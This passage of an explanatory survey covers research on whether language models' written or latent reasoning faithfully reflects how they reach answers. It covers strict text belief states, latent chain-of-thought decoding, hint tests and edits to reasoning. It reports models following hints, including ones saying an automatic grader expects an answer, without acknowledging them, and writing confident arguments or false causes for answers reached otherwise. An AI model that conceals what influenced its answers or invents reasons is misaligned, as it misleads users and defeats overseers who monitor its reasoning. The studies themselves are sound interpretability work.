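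In another BabyAI experiment, Qwen2.5VL-7B picked up the right object in 24% of runs without a map, 68% when it first drew a map in text, and only 16% when a program supplied a correct map. Giving the model the correct locations was therefore not enough to improve its performance. Wong and colleagues think drawing the map helps because it makes the model work through the positions step by step, though they note that the model may also have trouble reading a map in an unfamiliar layout.

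### Making the text the only route from the past

Most agents receive both their notes and the history that the notes summarise, so when such an agent acts sensibly, we can't tell whether its notes helped or it ignored them and reread the history. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with strict mediation, which means that the model no longer sees the history once it has written its notes.

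Gao and colleagues study world models, which predict what an agent will observe after an action. Let $h$ be the history of observations and actions so far, $a$ the next action, $o$ the next observation, $s$ the text state before the action and $s'$ the state after it. The true probabilities are $p$ and the model's are $q$. They compare three designs.

| Design | What the model generates |
|---|---|
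| Stateless | $o \sim q(\cdot \mid h, a)$ |
| Leaky | $s \sim q(\cdot \mid h)$, then $o \sim q(\cdot \mid s, h, a)$ |
| Strict | $s \sim q(\cdot \mid h)$, then $s' \sim q(\cdot \mid s, a)$, then $o \sim q(\cdot \mid s', a)$ |

In the boxes example, suppose the history includes moving the apple into Box 1 with the peach and closing the lid, and the next action is to open Box 1. A strict model first writes a note such as "Box 1: peach, apple, closed". In a second call, which contains only this note and the action, it writes "Box 1: peach, apple, open". In a third call, it turns the new note into "You see a peach and an apple". If the first note omits the apple, the later calls have no record of it. In the leaky design, the model could write "nothing to report" as its note and still get the answer from the history.

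Their first proposition concerns a strict model that predicts perfectly, so that $q(o \mid h, a) = p(o \mid h, a)$ for every history and action. It states that the text state is then sufficient:

$$p(o \mid h, a) = p(o \mid s, a).$$

If the model is perfect, then once you know the state and the action, the history adds no information about the next observation. The proof sketch is by contradiction. If two histories produced the same state but required different predictions, the later calls would make the same prediction for both, because they receive only the state. At least one prediction would be wrong, so the model would not be perfect.

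The argument works if the model always writes the same state for a given history, as it did in the tests. It can fail if the model writes states at random. Imagine several coins with different biases, and a model that has learned each coin's odds from the history. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, it writes "heads next" in 70% of runs and "tails next" in the others, and the later calls repeat the note. Its predictions then have exactly the right probabilities, but neither note gives the coin's odds. A further result in the paper avoids this problem by measuring the prediction error separately for each state. If the average error is $\epsilon$, then

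$$I(o; h \mid s, a) \le \epsilon,$$

where the left side is the information about the next observation that is in the history but missing from the state. An imperfect model with a small error therefore has a nearly sufficient state.

The second proposition states that a leaky model can predict perfectly while its state contains no information about the history, or $I(s; h) = 0$. To prove it, let the model write the same string every time and predict from the history. Good predictions therefore don't show whether a leaky model's notes are informative. They may be, since the proposition shows only that useless notes are possible.

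### Training a model to use its state

A language model won't necessarily write sufficient states just because the program hides the history. Gao and colleagues train it with a version of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a model writes several answers to the same prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. Ordinary GRPO has the model write one continuous text, so the later parts would still have access to the history. Their version uses a separate prompt for each stage:

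1. The model reads a history and writes four candidate states.
2. For each of these, it reads only the state and the action and writes four candidate next states.
3. For each next state, it writes four predicted observations, which makes 64 in total.
4. A program extracts the facts from each prediction and compares them with the facts in the real observation.
5. Each state receives the average score of the predictions that came from it.
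6. The training compares candidates that came from the same prompt and adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely. One model does all three jobs, so every comparison updates the same weights.

The score is an F1, which combines the share of predicted facts that are correct with the share of real facts that the prediction includes. Suppose a prediction lists four facts, two of them correct, and the real observation contains six facts. The shares are one half and one third, and the F1 is 0.4.

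The training also shapes how the model writes its states. The model loses half its score if a state is not a list of facts in a fixed format. It gets small bonuses for avoiding repetition, for including facts that appear in its predicted observation, and for leaving out facts that do not affect the prediction.

The tests used two text games. In TextWorld, players find ingredients and cook in a house with up to 12 rooms, and in ScienceWorld, they do simple science tasks. The simulators record the true situation, so Gao and colleagues could also calculate an F1 score for the states by comparing them with the facts needed to write the next observation. At horizon 1, the model predicts one step ahead, and at horizon 9, it predicts nine steps in a row, building on its own earlier predictions.

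| Game and model | Leaky, horizon 1 | Strict, horizon 1 | Leaky, horizon 9 | Strict, horizon 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.255 | 0.291 | 0.094 | 0.111 |
| TextWorld, Qwen3-4B | 0.290 | 0.305 | 0.106 | 0.210 |
| TextWorld, Qwen3-32B | 0.312 | 0.331 | 0.142 | 0.247 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.301 | 0.331 | 0.104 | 0.145 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3-4B | 0.502 | 0.536 | 0.218 | 0.418 |
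| ScienceWorld, Qwen3-32B | 0.557 | 0.598 | 0.263 | 0.501 |

The strict states were better in every row. At horizon 1 the differences were small, and most were within the margin of error, so the leaky models were still writing useful states. By horizon 9 the gap was large for the two bigger models. A leaky model learns to rely on a real history, but in a long prediction that history contains the model's own mistakes. A strict model gets the same kind of input in training and in long predictions.

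The strict design also lost little accuracy. On TextWorld at horizon 1, the observations that Qwen3-4B predicted had an F1 of 0.729 with the strict design and 0.728 with the stateless one. At horizon 9, the strict design scored 0.570 and the stateless one 0.505. The strict design's main drawbacks are that training takes about 1.6 times as much computation per step as training the leaky version, and that any information the first note leaves out is lost.

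### Whether a sufficient state is readable

Strict mediation guarantees that later steps get their information from the text, but not that the text has its ordinary meaning. The program that wrote the Catalan numbers with 10 added to each would pass the test, because its shifted numbers contain everything needed to compute the next one. A world model could also write "fridge" in place of "oven" and still predict perfectly, as long as its later calls used the word in the same way.

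Gao and colleagues made this less likely in their main experiments by fixing the vocabulary. The prompt lists the allowed terms with an English explanation of each. For example, `at(P, kitchen)` means the player is in the kitchen, and `closed(fridge)` means the fridge is closed. They note that strict mediation doesn't require a fixed vocabulary, and that they used one partly to make the states easier to score. As a result, the experiments don't show which words a model would use if it could choose its own.

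Rewarding only correct predictions produced states that mostly broke the format rules. The predicted observations were still as good at horizon 1 as with the full set of rewards (0.733 against 0.729), but they were worse at long horizons (0.408 against 0.570). The model evidently did not need well-formed lists of facts to predict one step ahead, though it needed something more for long predictions. This suggests that the well-formed states came from the additional rewards rather than from strict mediation. It is weak evidence about meaning, because a text can break a format rule and still be readable.

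Even with this help, the states are not very accurate. Qwen3-4B's states on TextWorld at horizon 9 have an F1 of 0.210. If they listed as many facts as the simulator's target, only about a fifth of those facts would match it. This score understates their accuracy, because the target includes only what the next observation needs, so a true fact about another room counts as an error. Still, a reader who relied on these states would often be misled.

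In one example from the paper, the player has walked from a bathroom into a corridor and looks around. The leaky model writes a state that puts the player in the bathroom, and it predicts a description of the bathroom. The strict model writes a state that correctly mentions the corridor, and it predicts a corridor, though with the wrong details. The strict model's state also contains `fried(cookbook)`, which may be a meaningless slip or something the model uses. Deleting the entry and running the later calls again would help settle this. Because the design is strict, that test would capture everything the entry contributes.

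The model's predictions also don't depend only on the state. The model learned in training what corridors in TextWorld tend to look like, and can fill in a description from that. This may be why its predicted observations scored 0.570 at horizon 9 while its states scored only 0.210, although the two scores measure different sets of facts. These experiments are about predicting observations, and Gao and colleagues did not test whether an agent that chooses its actions from such a state would be easier to explain.

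### Passing vectors instead of text

A system can also be strict without using text. Gao and colleagues built a version of their world model that passes a fixed number of vectors from one step to the next. With Qwen3-4B on TextWorld at horizon 9, its prediction score was 0.402, compared with 0.570 for the text version. The two versions used different training methods, so text may not be the reason for the difference. The experiment also doesn't show which version was easier to understand, because there is no list of facts to extract from a vector, and the paper reports no state score for the vector version.

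More evidence comes from models with a latent chain of thought, which reason in vectors before they answer. Researchers have mostly studied two of them, Coconut (Hao and colleagues, 2024) and CODI (Shen and colleagues, 2025). Each step turns the last vector into the next input:

$$h_t = F(x, e_1, \dots, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $F$ is one run of the model, $h_t$ is the final vector at the last position, and $g$ either leaves the vector unchanged (in Coconut) or passes it through a small network (in CODI). After a set number of these steps, often six, the model writes its answer. Both methods use written reasoning in training. Coconut gradually replaces the written steps with vectors, a few at a time. CODI runs a model that writes its steps alongside one that doesn't, and trains the second to produce a similar vector at a key point.

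Like models that write out their reasoning, these models are leaky because the question $x$ stays available throughout. They might answer correctly without using the vectors.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) trained both kinds of model from GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, then cut their reasoning short. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models that reason in vectors almost always gave the same answer with no vectors as with all six. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of it. Hao and colleagues had proposed that Coconut solves these puzzles by using its vectors to explore several paths at once. That explanation is hard to defend if the model doesn't need the vectors, though it could still do some kind of search while it reads the question.

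On arithmetic problems, by contrast, the models did need their vectors. To read them, Dilgren and Wiegreffe multiplied each vector by the unembedding matrix, as if the model were about to write a token, and listed the ten highest-scoring tokens. One problem asks how long it takes to do 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. For Coconut's vectors, 30 tops one list, 40 tops a later one, and 70, the correct total, tops another. When a model answered correctly, a search through such lists found all the steps of a known solution up to 65–93% of the time, depending on the model.

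This search needs a known solution, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a method that works without one. It proposes a step, then changes the question to see if the decoded numbers change to match. For example, if 30 stands for 3 times 10, it should become 40 when the number of crosswords changes from 3 to 4. The method found a sequence of steps that passed this test for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong answers, even though wrong answers are often the ones people most want to explain.

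*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) compares averaged groups of these vectors with the activations of a similar model that writes its steps, and finds that they are closely aligned. It also recovers words of the written steps from the vectors, and concludes that the vectors are faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning. The similarity shows that the vectors contain information about the steps, but not that the answer depends on that information, which is what "faithful" requires.

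Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested such claims with control models. The most useful control has the same training schedule as Coconut but receives fixed, learned tokens in place of its own vectors, so it cannot feed a result back in. It still showed the pattern that Hao and colleagues had interpreted as a search. On arithmetic, its activations matched the expected intermediate results more often overall than CODI's did. These patterns therefore don't require the feedback loop. The control may still calculate real intermediate results at those positions, so the decoded numbers could still be meaningful.

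They also removed the vectors, or the fixed tokens, from models built on GPT-2 Small and measured the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Logic, intact | Logic, removed | Arithmetic, intact | Arithmetic, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Control with fixed tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut with a disrupted training schedule | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

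The last model did better at arithmetic without its vectors. Aswal and colleagues also ran each model on one question while inserting activations from another, to see how far the output moved towards the other question's answer. Activations from the reasoning steps had no effect on logic puzzles, but on arithmetic, inserting all of them together strongly affected Coconut and CODI. They conclude that the vectors are "hidden computation, not hidden explanation", and that how much the vectors matter varies by task and model.

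*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) had reached a more negative conclusion about Coconut. It found that changing the model's vectors had little effect and concluded that they are mainly placeholders. That fits the results on logic puzzles but cannot be true in general, because Coconut does much worse at arithmetic without the vectors.

Developers can also train vectors to be more readable. According to *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026), when Coconut and CODI use more steps, training becomes unstable and the vectors become too similar. SIM-CoT prevents this by training an extra decoder to match each vector to a written step.

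None of these studies asked people to explain the same answers from both text and vectors, so none directly measured which is easier. Anyone can read written reasoning without a decoder or a known solution, whether the answer is right or wrong. In the logic puzzles, written reasoning also influenced the answer more than the vectors did. But for correct arithmetic answers, researchers could recover much of the expected working from the vectors too, probably because the models had learned from short written equations. The models were also small. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) covers a wider range, but its largest model is Qwen3-4B. Larger models with less supervision from written steps could be much harder to decode.

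## Experiments that edit the text and watch the output

Without strict mediation, reading a text doesn't show whether the model used it. Researchers can learn more by changing one part of the text, keeping the model and the rest of the input the same, and checking whether the answer changes. If the text explains the answer in the way a reader supposes, the answer should change when the edit seems decisive to the reader and stay the same when it seems trivial.

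Most later tests follow the pattern set by two papers from 2023. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues made seemingly trivial edits to prompts and found that the answers changed. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues damaged a model's written reasoning and found that on some tasks the answer usually stayed the same.

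### Trivial edits that change the answer

In one edit, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt's solved multiple-choice examples so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. They left the new question unchanged and measured how often the model chose the favoured letter, and whether its reasoning mentioned the pattern. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' reasoning never mentioned the order of the options, and when the pattern led them to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

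The blog post *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated* describes this as a test of a naive reader's assumption that the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer. Turpin and colleagues compared similar cases in which the pattern differed. The pattern affected the answer, but none of the written reasoning mentioned it. This comparison holds the reasoning only roughly constant, because the model writes new reasoning each time, so the pattern may have changed the answer by changing the arguments.

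The order of answer options seems to matter less in a simpler test on newer models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with public weights by moving a chosen wrong option to position A, with no examples to establish a pattern. The models switched to that option in 186 of 5,976 runs, or about 3%.

Formatting can still have a large effect, as Wong and colleagues found when they rewrote the Tower of Hanoi position as a matrix. *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work*, a 2026 post from Redwood Research, describes an edit that added a black square beside the correct option in ten solved examples and beside a wrong option in the real question. Nothing in the prompt explained the square. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to the marked option on 24% of the questions where it could have done so. Switching may be reasonable, because a mark that has been right ten times is good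 evidence even if it has nothing to do with the subject. The evaluation tests whether the model's reasoning mentions the mark.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) made this into a standard test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They inserted a hint pointing to one option without changing the question or the options. Among the cases where the model switched to the hinted option, they measured how often its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

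Young repeated the test with 498 questions and similar hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate depended heavily on the type of hint but had little relation to model size.

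| What the prompt tells the model | Switched answers with the hint acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 53.9% |
| A metadata tag lists this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made the model more likely to mention them. The Redwood post used the original wording and still didn't reproduce the earlier result. R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Chen, Benton and colleagues had reported, and acknowledged them more often in its reasoning.

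Part of the disagreement comes from the judge, which is usually another language model. When Redwood's researchers replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3 Opus as the judge of the same R1 reasoning, the rate dropped close to the 2025 figure. In Young's data, one judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the professor in 53.9% of cases, while a combination of keyword rules and a panel of three models found that it did in 97.3%. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young concludes that such a rate is not an objective property of a model.

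In one example from the Redwood post where the judges disagreed, R1 was answering a law question, and a metadata tag gave the answer as B. R1 worked through the legal rule, reached B and then added that the metadata confirmed this. Claude 3 Opus decided that the reasoning depended on the tag, but Claude Opus 4.8 decided that it didn't. To find out whether R1 needed the tag, someone would have to remove it and ask the question again several times.

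Anthropic had said in several of its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, that hint tests no longer worked because its recent models seldom used the hints. The Redwood post tested 30 models, up to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that all still follow hints, though newer Claude models follow wrong hints less than Claude models from early 2025 did. The GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow wrong hints, and they rarely mentioned them. But for all the GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models, the judge saw only a summary of the reasoning, which could leave out a hint mentioned in the full reasoning.

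All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. A correct hint can matter only when the model's first answer was wrong, and models sometimes correct such answers without the hint's help when asked again. After the researchers removed every question where this happened, the median gap was still 19 points. Cornish and Rogers found a larger difference with DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles. Young reports that the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. So users are less likely to learn about a hint when it led to a correct answer.

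### Decisive edits that leave the answer alone

Lanham and colleagues experimented on the model's own reasoning. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 samples of reasoning per question from a model with 175 billion parameters. Most samples were three to six sentences long. The question stayed in the prompt throughout.

| Edit to the reasoning | What happens next | What they measured |
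|---|---|---|
| Cut it off after some sentence | The model answers at once | Whether the answer is the same as with the full reasoning |
| Replace one sentence with a mistaken version | The model continues from the mistake, then answers | Whether the answer is the same as before |
| Replace all of it with dots | The model answers at once | Accuracy |
| Have another model reword the beginning | The model continues from there, then answers | Accuracy |

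In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model must find the share of the population that has at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose 7.2%. After the edit changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning, the model continued with 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. (Lanham and colleagues describe this as the closest option, though 7.2% is slightly closer.) The written step clearly affected the answer, since the model used the edited figure even though the question still gave 24%.

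On other tasks the edits made little difference. The second and third columns below show the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over the possible positions of the edit.

| Task | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
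| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 7% | 15% | 82% | 84% |
| School science (ARC Easy) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

On the easiest science questions, the model almost always gave the same answer as it would have without written reasoning, though a reader might well think the reasoning led to the answer. The logic questions show that reasoning can influence answers without helping much, because it often changed the answer there but hardly improved accuracy.

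Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no gain over answering directly, so the benefit of reasoning did not come from the extra computing time. Rewording the reasoning did little harm, which is evidence against the idea that this model stored useful information in its choice of words. The rewording test would not detect a code like the shifted Catalan numbers, because rewording normally leaves numbers unchanged.

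An unchanged answer can have several explanations. The model may have settled on the answer before writing anything, or it may have used the reasoning but corrected the inserted error. For example, if someone changes the longest side of the 5–12–13 triangle from 13 to 16 and the model continues by adding 5, 12 and 13, it must have got the 13 from somewhere else, and it could have recalculated it from the question. The inserted sentence may also not have been wrong, since Lanham and colleagues found their mistakes plausible only about 80% of the time or more. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that a changed answer doesn't prove that the model relied only on the written reasoning, or that the reasoning included all the relevant computation.

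How the model writes its reasoning affects these results. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) had models split a question into smaller ones and answer those first. Inserting mistakes into this kind of reasoning changed the final answer much more often than inserting them into ordinary reasoning.

A final answer can also stay the same while the model becomes much less sure of it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore measured confidence. They corrupted one step, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", and removed every step after it. The question and the earlier steps stayed the same. Let $D$ be the lead of the correct answer's logit over the best wrong one, divided by the typical spread of the model's logits. Their score is

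$$100 \times \frac{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupt}}}{|D_{\text{clean}}|}.$$

If the lead falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the score is −50, meaning the damaged reasoning made the model more confident in the correct answer.

On school maths problems, the average score was 96.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 96.1 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B. On logic puzzles about invented creatures, Llama scored 20.6, DeepSeek-Coder 84.3 and Gemma −52.5, although all three got at least 99% of the puzzles right. A reader could not tell from three correct solutions that the models depended on them so differently.

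Ye and colleagues infer that Gemma had computed the answer beforehand and that the written steps interfered. Their design can't settle this, because each edit corrupts one step and also removes the later ones. They acknowledge the related problem that a low score may only mean that the earlier steps were already enough.

They also report that a step's influence peaks 70–85% of the way through the reasoning and then decays, but their own figures vary more widely. On the maths problems, the peak comes as early as step 5 of 8 for DeepSeek-Coder. On the logic puzzles, it comes at the last of 16 steps for both Llama and DeepSeek-Coder, so no decay can be observed.

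Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared tests of this kind with human judgements. They used a public collection of reasoning from four models, in which people had labelled about 1,300 examples as faithful or unfaithful. One of the tests removes a single step $i$ at a time and measures how far the probability of the answer $a$ moves, averaged over all $T$ steps:

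$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \left| P(a \mid \text{all steps}) - P(a \mid \text{all steps except } i) \right|.$$

A high score is supposed to indicate faithful reasoning. If the score worked perfectly, a randomly chosen faithful example would always score higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. If the score were useless, this would happen half the time. It happened only 35% of the time, so unfaithful examples tended to score higher.

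Angdembay and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. A model that can solve a problem works out a deleted step again, so the deletion hardly matters. If a model couldn't have worked out the answer and wrote an argument to fit it, the model may depend on every line. Among correct answers, the average score was 0.230 for reasoning that people had labelled faithful and 0.405 for reasoning they had labelled unfaithful. The test measures how much the model depends on the text, and a capable model may not depend on the text even when it is perfectly accurate.

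The "two regimes" of the title are correct and wrong answers. Of the unfaithful examples, 69% had wrong answers, and none of the automatic scores could reliably separate faithful from unfaithful reasoning when the answer was wrong. A language model used as a judge did better, but its success rate on the same kind of comparison fell from 83% for correct answers to 68% for wrong ones. These figures are valid only if the human labels are right, and the labellers had only the text to judge from. They probably also knew which answers were wrong, as Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge, and may have been quicker to label the reasoning for those answers unfaithful.

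To avoid relying on labels, Angdembay and colleagues collected cases in which a model got a problem wrong, received a hint and then gave the right answer without mentioning the hint. The step-removal score again went in the opposite direction from the one expected. But when they gave the model the same problems again without a hint, it solved 59% of them, so in many of these cases the hint may not have caused the change.

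### An omitted cause and a false cause

Suppose a prompt asks for the perimeter of the triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, and a note elsewhere in the prompt gives the longest side as 13 cm. The model copies the 13 from the note. It could then write either of these:

- **Omitted cause:** "The longest side is 13 cm. 5 + 12 + 13 = 30."
- **False cause:** "By the Pythagorean theorem, the longest side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm. 5 + 12 + 13 = 30."

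Neither version mentions the note, so a hint test would count both as unfaithful. But everything in the short version accurately describes what the model did. The longer version attributes the 13 to a calculation the model never used.

The difference affects whether a reader can predict the model's answers. If an experimenter changes the legs to 6 cm and 8 cm but leaves the note alone, the model answers 6 + 8 + 13 = 27. The short version doesn't show whether the 13 will change, so a careful reader makes no prediction. A reader who believes the longer version wrongly predicts a longest side of 10 cm and an answer of 24. Models do sometimes write explanations that give false causes. Researchers have traced a model's internal processing as it worked backwards from a hinted answer to steps that would lead there.

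Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse incomplete reasoning with false reasoning. A short text can't list everything that influenced an answer, so reasoning that omits the hint is incomplete but not necessarily false. They ran a hint test on three small models, found that at least 80% of the switched answers came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint, and then examined those cases in other ways.

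Replacing the reasoning with three dots often changed the answer, in up to 60% of cases for one model and type of hint. The reasoning therefore affected the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

They also sampled reasoning for each question 128 times and kept the samples that ended in the hinted answer. If $c$ of the $n$ remaining samples mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ random samples does so is

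$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With a hint from a professor, this chance reached almost 90% at $k = 16$ for Gemma-3-4B, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. It barely rose for hints in metadata or black squares. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence that the model uses the hint in its reasoning every time but only sometimes mentions it in the text.

The increase is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that mentions a hint in 13% of samples, independently each time, will mention it at least once in 16 samples about 89% of the time, but a user normally sees only one sample. A single-sample rate close to zero would explain the flat curves for the other hints.

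Their best evidence separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the reasoning that the model writes for it. Let $x_h$ be the question with the hint added, and $c_h$ the reasoning that the model writes in response. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c),$$

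averaged over questions. As an invented example, say that the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 at first. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 0.30, and using the new reasoning without the hint raises it to 0.60. The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.50.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. So the reasoning carried part of the hint's influence on the answer. With metadata, which gives the answer outright, the direct effect was usually larger.

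This counters the claim that reasoning which omits a hint has no effect on the answer, but it doesn't show that such reasoning is accurate. Either triangle text would lead the model to 30 if pasted into a prompt without the note, because both contain the 13. A text that gives a false cause can have as large an indirect effect as one that only omits something. The effect could also come from a final line that states the answer, and Lanham and colleagues found such a line in almost all of their model's reasoning.

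The judge in this study was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the texts it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of all the texts that mentioned the hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on texts that contained no hint words, and the results still held.

Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but argue that any notable amount of unfaithful reasoning is dangerous when people rely on it. A low acknowledgement rate means readers can't count on the text to mention what influenced the answer, but none of these tests directly measures how often the stated reasons are false.

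*Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning* suggests that a model leaves a hint out of its chain of thought because training that rewards correct and fairly short answers gives it little reason to mention where an idea came from.

### Tasks that need written steps

A model that can answer a question in one run may get it right whatever it writes first, but this is less likely when it needs to work out intermediate steps. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found that written reasoning helped substantially only on mathematical, logical and algorithmic problems. On addition problems, Lanham and colleagues found that models' answers depended less on the written steps when there were fewer numbers to add, and that larger models depended on them less than smaller ones did.

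Emmons and colleagues (2025) applied this to hint tests. They argued that if a model can use a hint only after a calculation too long for one run, the calculation has to appear in the text. They tested only Gemini models. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) repeated the experiment on 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. For each model, they chose 60 hard science questions that it could usually answer and added a hint pointing to a wrong option. A simple hint named the option, while a complex one gave a sum the model had to solve to find it. They measured how often the model followed the hint without mentioning it, minus how often it chose that option with no hint.

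With simple hints, the difference was above zero for every model, from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most of them. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but almost always disclosed this in its reasoning. The results support Emmons and colleagues, but Dhoot and colleagues point out that they don't show why a model ignores a complex hint. It may be unable to solve the sum without writing it out, or writing the sum out may make it less likely to use the result.

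Models differ in which tasks they need written steps for, so a test on one model can't establish that another needs them. Dhoot and colleagues measured this need by subtracting a model's accuracy without reasoning from its accuracy with reasoning. For multiplying long numbers, the difference was at most 12 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and between 44 and 56 for GPT-5.5.

Even when a model could solve a complex hint in one run, without writing anything, it followed the hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time. Models didn't need to write about these hints, so the habit of mentioning them presumably comes from training. To see how training affects it, Dhoot and colleagues tested four successive versions of OLMo-3, an open model, with simple hints. The version that had just been trained on worked examples followed hints most often, but was also the most likely to acknowledge the ones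 it followed. It often derived the correct answer, noticed that the hint disagreed, and wrote that it was giving in. The next version, further trained on preferences between pairs of answers, followed fewer hints but left a larger share of those unmentioned in its reasoning. It more often argued for the hinted option and presented it as its own conclusion.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR recommends treating reasoning text as a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks that need a lot of memory or planning, and not as an account of how the model thinks. This fits the experiments fairly well. If a model writes out a long calculation, it probably used it, but a paragraph of reasons for an easy answer needs checking.

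### Information that readers don't see

All these edits change something that a person can at least see. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a case in which people could read every character of a text and still miss what it contained, and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A prompt tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
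2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards any output that contains something else.
3. A second model, the student, trains on the numbers without ever seeing the prompt about cats.
4. Someone asks the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

The numbers look arbitrary to a person but contain a trace of the teacher's preference. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues had earlier found this trace where the teacher and the student would have predicted different tokens. When Schrodi's group left those tokens out of the training, the student no longer picked up the preference.

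The effect is fragile in the open models that Nief and colleagues studied. It depends on LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model's weights, and on the size of the add-on. It vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depends on the prompt. When the preference being tested was for wolves, a Qwen model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but they trained those through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the training method.

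Subliminal learning requires training on thousands of examples, so it is not evidence that a model stores hidden messages in its notes or reasoning. It does show that a person can read all of a text, understand it as well as anyone could, and still not know what a model can learn from it.

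## Studies of what people learn from reading the text

Editing a text shows how a model uses it, but researchers have to test readers to find out whether reading the text gives them a correct idea of the model. Many have already built methods on the assumption that it does.

### How often researchers rely on reasoning text

Barez and colleagues tried to count the papers that claim reasoning text makes a model interpretable. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, from April 2024 to June 2025, that mentioned chain of thought in the abstract and were at least eight pages long. GPT-4o sorted the papers into five levels, from making no such claim (level 0) to relying on it for safety or deployment (level 4). It had to choose each paper's level by identifying which of the paper's claims would become false if reasoning text didn't reflect the model's computation.

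It placed 18.6% of the papers at level 3, where part of the method depends on the text, for example when researchers diagnose a model's errors by reading its reasoning. Another 3.1% were at level 4, for a total of 21.7%. The share was higher for medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robots (14 of 37). For law and finance it was 3 of 13, too small a sample to conclude much.

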